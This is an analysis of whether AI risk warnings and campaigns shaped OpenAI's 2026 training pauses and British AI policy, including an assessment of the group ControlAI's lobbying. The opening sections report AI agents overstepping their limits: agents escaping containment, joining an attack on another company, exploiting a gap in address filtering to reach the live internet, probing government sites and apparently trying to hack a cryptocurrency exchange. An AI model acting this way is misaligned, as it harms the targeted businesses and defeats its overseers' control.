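OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the first pause. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, and a new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. These are OpenAI's own statements. Smaller training runs continued, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

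The September warnings can't have caused a pause that ended in August. Earlier warnings may have contributed, because in December 2023, after both open letters, OpenAI published the framework that defined the danger level for Astra. But the hack alone is enough to explain the pause. A company whose software has just broken into another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop, regardless of what its managers think about extinction risk.

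The second pause began 12 days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the warnings could have influenced it, but OpenAI gave technical reasons. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the filtering of website addresses and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI said that its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run) was based on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet.

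Outside influence is plausible because the September incident was so small. In July, thousands of agents had escaped and hundreds had joined an attack on another company. In September, OpenAI halted at least as much work as it had in July because one agent had sent queries to a chatbot. The warnings may have made managers less willing to take risks.

The pause has several rival explanations, though. A second escape, a month after OpenAI had announced better security, was embarrassing in itself. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, also mentions pressure from lawmakers. The incident may also have involved more than the escape, because Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the research firm Transluce had found signs of an OpenAI agent trying to hack a cryptocurrency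 exchange that same weekend.

Some of OpenAI's leaders favoured slowing down before Coxon spoke out. On 7 September Willison (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as writing that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one understands the stakes. Pachocki expressed this view a day before the insiders' warnings, so those warnings probably don't explain all of OpenAI's caution.

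The dates within that week matter too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September, but Condon reported that OpenAI made the decision on the 25th, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Both could be right if OpenAI stopped the affected training run at once and widened the halt later, as its technical report on the incident suggests. Between those dates, Altman addressed the UN Security Council and Senator Sanders unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence. Internal messages from those five days could show whether outside pressure led OpenAI to extend a halt for repairs into a general pause.

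Analysts should also check whether other laboratories stopped training in late September. Anthropic and Google heard the same warnings but had not just discovered this gap in their security, so a pause at either company would be better evidence that the warnings had influence than OpenAI's pause was.

OpenAI's pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a seventh of the six months the pause letter had asked of every laboratory. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported in October that training had restarted without internet access, so the pauses left at least one restriction in place.

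In November OpenAI also let researchers from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This resembles the independent audits that campaigners had demanded in September, although they wanted audits to be compulsory. The White House Accord had also committed OpenAI to outside evaluation, so the resemblance doesn't show that the campaigners caused OpenAI to let the researchers in.

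### The slowdown and the antitrust suit

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Altman and Musk publicly backed a slowdown, which was close to the pause letter's demand. But a statement of support is easy to make and easy to abandon, so its value as evidence depends on what their companies did next.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Each company may slow down on its own, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back what they sell, because customers then get less for their money. The subscribers allege that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to such an agreement, although American courts usually require more proof than similar statements.

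The lawsuit makes inaction harder to interpret. A company that accepts the warnings may still keep going, because stopping alone would help its rivals and agreeing with them to stop could be illegal. But a company that never intended to slow down can also use antitrust law as an excuse. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. If the government offers a waiver, analysts can see which companies use it. Until then, they can look at steps that need no agreement, such as a company postponing its own largest training run.

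*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before its AI passes agreed levels of ability. OpenAI left the exact levels open, so the proposal does not yet require anyone to stop.

OpenAI also published figures showing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changed over time. If the company keeps publishing them, an analyst could check whether progress slowed after September. The check would have to cover at least several months, because models released soon after a warning may have finished most of their training before it.

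### Warnings that helped to start AI companies

Early warnings about AI also helped create some of the companies that later warnings were meant to restrain. In 2010 two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute organised. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers.

Fear of AI was also part of why OpenAI was founded. In 2014 Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The next year Altman emailed Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety left to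 start Anthropic.

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had done more than anyone else to speed up the development of human-level AI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the emails and investments also suggest that Yudkowsky had this kind of influence.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. Google was already investing heavily in AI, and its researchers published the design behind today's chatbots in 2017. Without the early warnings, someone would probably still have built similar systems, perhaps later and with less research on safety. An evaluation that begins with the pause letter leaves out this effect, which could be the largest that warnings have had on companies.

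### Does talk of catastrophe serve the companies?

Some critics think the companies benefit from the warnings. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives tried to avoid regulation in a different way, by talking about enormous future dangers instead of present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, so that they could claim that only they knew how to control the technology.

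The evidence offered is mostly about timing. An American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and then praised the voluntary rules AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely noticed that the story was effective.

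Other critics add that talk of extinction is good advertising because it makes AI products sound powerful. They argue that warnings meant to slow the AI race attract investment and speed it up.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that warnings about AI attracted investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed the people who issued warnings. They also note that many signatories of the extinction statement had no AI business to protect. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral source, but that doesn't affect its point about ChatGPT.

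There are other reasons to doubt that the industry adopted a common strategy. In early 2015, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI did not exist yet, and it would be years before it had a product to protect from regulation. Meta had as much reason as its rivals to avoid rules on present harms, but Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, dismissed speculation about future AI and said current problems deserved full attention. When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, it kept its rules on present harms, such as those for software that ranks job applicants.

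The critics' suspicion is still reasonable. OpenAI and Google fought SB 1047, a bill about the kind of catastrophe their leaders had warned of. They might have done so because they like the publicity but not the rules, or because they took the danger seriously but thought the bill was badly designed. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is some evidence against the critics, though the law mostly required what the company already did.

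Motive and effect need separate evidence, because an executive who sincerely fears extinction may still distract legislators, and a cynical one may prompt a useful law. Survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that extinction warnings do not distract the public, but the experiments did not test legislators. If Kayser-Bril is right, the warnings had a large effect on policy, but the opposite of the one many signatories wanted. That would contradict the claim that the warnings had no effect.

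Lobbying records would help to reveal motives. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to impose safety and security requirements on developers. If the company means this, its lobbyists should support at least one of the binding bills now before Congress, including provisions that would cost it money. If its warnings are a way to avoid rules, its lobbyists should praise regulation in general but oppose each bill. The records would also show whether companies lobby hardest against rules on present harms.

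King and Soule's method could test the claim about advertising. An analyst would check whether the share prices of listed AI companies rose more than usual on days when executives issued warnings, leaving out days with product news. If they regularly did, investors were probably treating danger as a sign of value. But there have been few such days, and a small effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price changes.

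The best evidence would be what executives wrote to each other in private. Historians know a lot about the tobacco industry's strategy because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, mostly more than 40 years after the Plaza Hotel meeting. The antitrust suit could produce similar evidence much sooner. If a judge allows it to proceed, the subscribers' lawyers can demand messages from September 2026 in which the companies' leaders discussed why they were backing a slowdown.

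## How far should a campaign's own account of its influence be trusted?

Campaign groups know how many meetings they held and who signed their statements, so their accounts are usually good evidence of what they did. They know much less about what would have happened without them, and they have donors to persuade. A 2026 assessment of the British group ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence, has the same strength and weakness.

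### What ControlAI reported

In December 2024, ControlAI began contacting British politicians it had never met and offering to brief them on the risk of extinction from AI. About three full-time staff did this work. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, including 93 MPs and peers at Westminster and 32 members of devolved legislatures. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and in March the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft.

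These figures come from an assessment by two members of Torchbearer Community, one of whom posts online as lgonza. They disclose that ControlAI staff helped found their group, that the group works with ControlAI, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft. They also recommend giving ControlAI more money. Anyone can check the debates and the amendment in the public record, but the number of meetings and the conversion rate depend on ControlAI's own records.

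The meetings did not produce all the signatures. Even if all 160 were with politicians who didn't yet support the campaign, a 48.5% conversion rate would give about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so politicians must have signed without a meeting or before theirs began. ControlAI estimates that emails from its British subscribers won over 5 to 10 politicians. Some of the rest probably agreed with the statement already.

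Politicians who accept a meeting are also not typical, because anyone who thinks the risk of extinction from AI is nonsense can ignore the invitation. If, for example, ControlAI had contacted 1,000 politicians to get its 160 meetings, the 78 who signed would be about 8% of those it approached.

It is debatable how much a signature commits a politician to. The assessors rate the statement as demanding to sign, but signatories don't themselves say that AI could cause extinction. They agree that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk a priority, and they ask the government to keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. The statement's strongest claim is that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".

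### What became of the amendment

Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (NC12) was the campaign's most concrete result. It would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Ministers would also have had to report every six months on possible causes, including superintelligent AI. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment, including two Conservatives.

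MPs debated the bill on 16 June, after the assessors had finished counting. Sobel spoke, but MPs did not vote on NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's summary of the bill's remaining stages (2026) lists votes on three other amendments, all of which failed, the closest by 84 votes. The Commons then passed the bill.

Peers were still calling for a shutdown power when Kelly (2026) published *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* on 7 September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government rejected the idea within days, arguing that a shutdown in Britain would achieve little if the same models remained available elsewhere.

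ControlAI also wrote a bill to ban superintelligence, which Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach. Support for a ban from that many parliamentarians is better evidence of commitment than the original signatures, because a ban goes well beyond Labour's manifesto.

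On 19 October the government tabled its own AI amendment to the cyber security bill. The amendment was meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

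The evidence that this was a late victory for NC12 is thin, though a campaigner could present it as one. Inspecting a company is different from shutting down a data centre. Another amendment on the June list, which would have sent data on AI incidents to the AI Security Institute, was closer to what the government proposed. By October ministers had also seen the summer's break-ins and heard the September warnings. They belonged to a new government, which had disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) by July (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Officials' drafting notes could show whether anyone used NC12 as a starting point.

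### The other campaigns

The assessors compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns that they describe as well known and relatively successful. This is a hard test in one way, because recruiting politicians as fast as a famous campaign is impressive. But like many studies of social movements, the comparison has a selection bias, because it leaves out campaigns that won little support and then ended.

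The assessors calculate that ControlAI recruited about 94 politicians a year, or 31 per member of its parliamentary staff. Those figures include members of the devolved legislatures, while the figures for its closest rivals cover only Westminster. The table uses the assessors' data but counts only MPs and peers.

| Campaign | Supporters a year | Parliamentary staff | Supporters a year per staff member |
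|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 70 | About 3 | 23 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

On this count ControlAI is still fast, but two campaigns were faster and Zero Hour may have been more efficient. The table slightly understates ControlAI's efficiency, because its staff spent some of their time on the devolved legislatures. It also makes other campaigns' paid staff look less efficient by comparison, because volunteers did much of Zero Hour's work. However, comparing ControlAI's first 16 months with Zero Hour's first five and a half years helps ControlAI, because the politicians who are easiest to persuade tend to sign first. It would be better to compare the first 16 months of each campaign.

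Campaigns can also lose supporters at elections. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's cross-party support protects it somewhat, but the assessors' count ended two days before elections in Scotland and Wales, so some of the 32 signatories from devolved legislatures may have lost their seats almost immediately.

The Big Ask, the most ambitious comparison, was a campaign for a law requiring Britain to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, signed a motion of support. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in November 2008.

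The assessors compared those 18 months with ControlAI's 16, but the two campaigns had reached different steps of the outcome ladder. By the end of those periods, the Big Ask had a promise of legislation from the government, which controls most of the Commons timetable, while ControlAI had signatures and an amendment from a backbencher.

The assessors also credit the Big Ask with producing the Climate Change Act, a claim that needs as much scrutiny as any about ControlAI. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and made the environment central to changing his party's image, so Labour had an electoral reason to act. The government also published its own Stern Review on the economics of climate change about two weeks before announcing the bill. But Friends of the Earth may have influenced Cameron too, in which case his support was partly a result of the campaign.

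### 530 meetings to one

The assessors argue that ControlAI achieved its results against a much larger lobbying effort. From October 2024 to December 2025, they counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI. At DSIT, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1.

The 530 meetings and the one meeting are not directly comparable. More than 50 organisations shared the 530, about ten each, while ControlAI is a single group that mostly wanted to meet backbenchers. MPs don't have to publish their meetings, so there is no official record to compare with ControlAI's 160 briefings. Companies also meet ministers about investment, skills and public contracts, and an executive may use a meeting to ask for safety rules. The assessors accept that the comparison is not like for like, and that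 meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

The DSIT ratio is more informative because it compares access to the same ministers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers, gives a similar count for the European Commission. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Both counts show who got access, but not whether it changed any decisions.

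### Would they have signed anyway?

The assessors acknowledge that they can't separate ControlAI's method from its skill in using it, that signatures are not policy, and that speed is only one measure of a campaign. They also say they didn't search every legislature to confirm that ControlAI's signatories were the first group of lawmakers to acknowledge extinction risk from AI.

The most serious limitation is that some politicians might have reached the same view without a briefing. The assessors respond that ControlAI must have been the main contributor because lawmakers have acknowledged the danger this strongly only in Britain. That is plausible, but Britain also hosted the first AI safety summit and created the AI Security Institute, and either could have made its politicians more receptive.

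Legislators elsewhere have also become more interested in AI risk. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Talking about the subject is a smaller step than signing ControlAI's statement. But if interest was growing anyway, some of the British signatories would probably have come to agree with it eventually, even without the campaign.

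A reader of *the spectre haunting the ai safety community*, an essay on AI safety strategy, raised a different objection, that it is unclear whether demanding an immediate halt to superintelligence works better than building support for the AI Security Institute and improving tests of AI models. This doesn't undermine the assessors' figures if they only set out to compare how fast campaigns recruit politicians. But it still applies to their conclusion that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to spend money on preventing extinction. None of the eight other campaigns worked on AI, and the comparison measures staff rather than money.

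### Contribution analysis

Evaluators who can't observe what would have happened without a campaign often use contribution analysis to judge whether they can reasonably conclude that the campaign helped to produce an outcome. As Tsui and Lucas describe it, evaluators can infer a contribution if the campaign had a sound theory of how its work would lead to the outcome, it did the work, the expected results followed in order, and other influences were small or accounted for.

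Here is how the method might apply to ControlAI.

| Expected result | Evidence | Other influences |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians learn about the risk | More than 160 meetings | News coverage and other campaigners |
| They sign the statement | 125 signatures | Some already agreed |
| They act in Parliament | Two Lords debates and NC12 | Sobel and others may have raised the issue anyway |
| Ministers change policy | They rejected a shutdown power and a ban, then proposed inspections | AI break-ins, the September warnings and a new government |

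ControlAI almost certainly contributed to NC12, since it helped to draft the text. There is no good evidence yet that it changed government policy.

Contribution analysis can't prove what caused an outcome, and it can also discourage cooperation. Tsui and Lucas describe an evaluation of a family planning programme that the charity Marie Stopes International ran in Bangladesh. The evaluators found plausible links between the charity's work and national policy, but the method gave organisations a reason to work alone, because each found it harder to show its own contribution within a partnership. If donors to AI campaigns reward only contributions they can identify, they may weaken the broad coalitions that campaigners need.

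### Judge the campaign or the campaigner?

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue that evaluators should pay less attention to single campaigns and more to the skill of the people running them. They compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions, which both ended in 2010. Both campaigns had plenty of money and had spent years building coalitions. Congress passed the health law, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck.

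They therefore advise funders to look at whether an organisation notices political changes early, adapts when its tactics stop working, and has the respect of its peers. They compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who has to draw conclusions from unreliable sources. Even other campaigners are unreliable judges, because they may be too harsh about rivals and too generous about friends.

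A simple calculation supports judging a group on a long record rather than a single campaign. Suppose a skilled group wins 20% of its campaigns and an unskilled one wins 10%, and an evaluator starts out thinking a group is equally likely to be either. From that 50% starting point, one defeat lowers the probability that the group is skilled to 47%, ten defeats in a row lower it to 24%, and three wins in ten campaigns raise it to 78%.

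No AI group has a record that long, so evaluators would have to rely heavily on personal judgement, which outsiders can't easily check. A later article in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR) disputed the claim that evaluating advocacy is more an art than a science. Evaluators who replied to Teles and Schmitt in SSIR agreed that advocacy is different, but said they could still ask campaigners to state their assumptions and check later which were wrong. One of ControlAI's assumptions is that politicians who sign will go on to act. Evaluators could test this by counting how many of the 125 have since spoken, voted or put their names to a bill.

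An organisation's survival is a poor substitute for a record of this kind. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict laws on catastrophic risk, ran out of money and closed in 2025. In two years its staff had held 406 meetings in congressional offices, about 17 a month compared with ControlAI's 10. Its staff also said they had persuaded offices to accept safety changes to three draft bills.

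The Center for AI Policy's closure is some evidence against it, since funders may have noticed real problems. The group had hired too quickly, and two early members left over disagreements about direction. But funders also tend to prefer research to advocacy, and a group can lose its grants while the bills it edited are still before Congress. Another group may survive because it is good at raising money. The center's 406 meetings also don't show that it was more effective than ControlAI, because a congressional aide is usually easier to meet than an MP.

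### Brief a random half first

ControlAI's three briefers can't meet every politician at once, so they have to choose an order. If they chose it at random, they could measure their own effect with little extra work. They would brief a random half of the legislators who had agreed to a meeting now, and the rest six months later. Before the second half had their meetings, someone who didn't know who had been briefed would count how many legislators in each group had mentioned AI risk in public. Because everyone in both groups had agreed to a meeting, willingness to meet could not explain a difference between them.

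Suppose 5% of the waiting group mention AI risk, compared with 12% of the briefed group. With 100 legislators in each, that is 5 people against 12. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

The 7-point difference is about 1.8 standard errors, and researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance. With 300 in each group, the standard error falls to 2.3 points and the difference is about 3.1 standard errors, which is convincing.

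With ControlAI's 160 meetings, each group would have had only 80 legislators, and the difference between the groups would have been 1.6 standard errors. At ControlAI's pace of ten meetings a month, briefing 300 legislators would take two and a half years. Several advocacy organizations could run the experiment together in different legislatures.

A smaller experiment could test the conversion rate. ControlAI would brief half the group first, then email the same statement to both halves. If 48.5% of the briefed half and 20% of the waiting half signed, the briefings would account for 28.5 of the 48.5 percentage points. With 80 people in each half, that difference would be about four standard errors. The result would still show only an effect on signatures, not on policy.

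### Experiments on real legislators

Researchers have run experiments of this kind in American state legislatures, with mixed results. In New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent randomly chosen legislators the results of a poll of their constituents on a spending proposal. This made them more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised support for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

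Both experiments used the opinions of voters, whom legislators have an obvious reason to please. ControlAI's briefings are more like ordinary lobbying, and the evidence that lobbying influences legislators is weaker. Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer found no effect in four lobbying experiments in two state legislatures, although Zelizer had earlier found that briefings made legislators more likely to co-sponsor bills.

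*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also gives reasons to expect little from a single meeting. Ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps, one of the best-known methods of persuasion, changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations on average. If a briefing raised the share of legislators who mention AI risk from 5% to 7%, rather than to 12%, researchers would need about 2,200 legislators in each group to detect the effect reliably, which is more than all the MPs and peers at Westminster. They might learn more by comparing legislators who had one meeting with legislators who had four.

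Legislators also talk to each other, which can hide a briefing's effect. Zelizer found that briefing some legislators influenced colleagues who shared their offices. If briefed MPs told their colleagues about AI risk, mentions in the waiting group might rise from 5% to 8%. The difference between the groups would then shrink from 7 points to 4. Even with 300 MPs in each group, that is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the experiment would seem to have failed.

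Researchers can reduce this problem by randomly choosing whole offices, committees or legislatures instead of individuals. Briefing everyone in some American state legislatures and nobody in others would keep most conversations within one group. But members of the same legislature influence each other and hear the same local news, so the 50 states would provide far less independent evidence than 7,400 or so unconnected legislators would.
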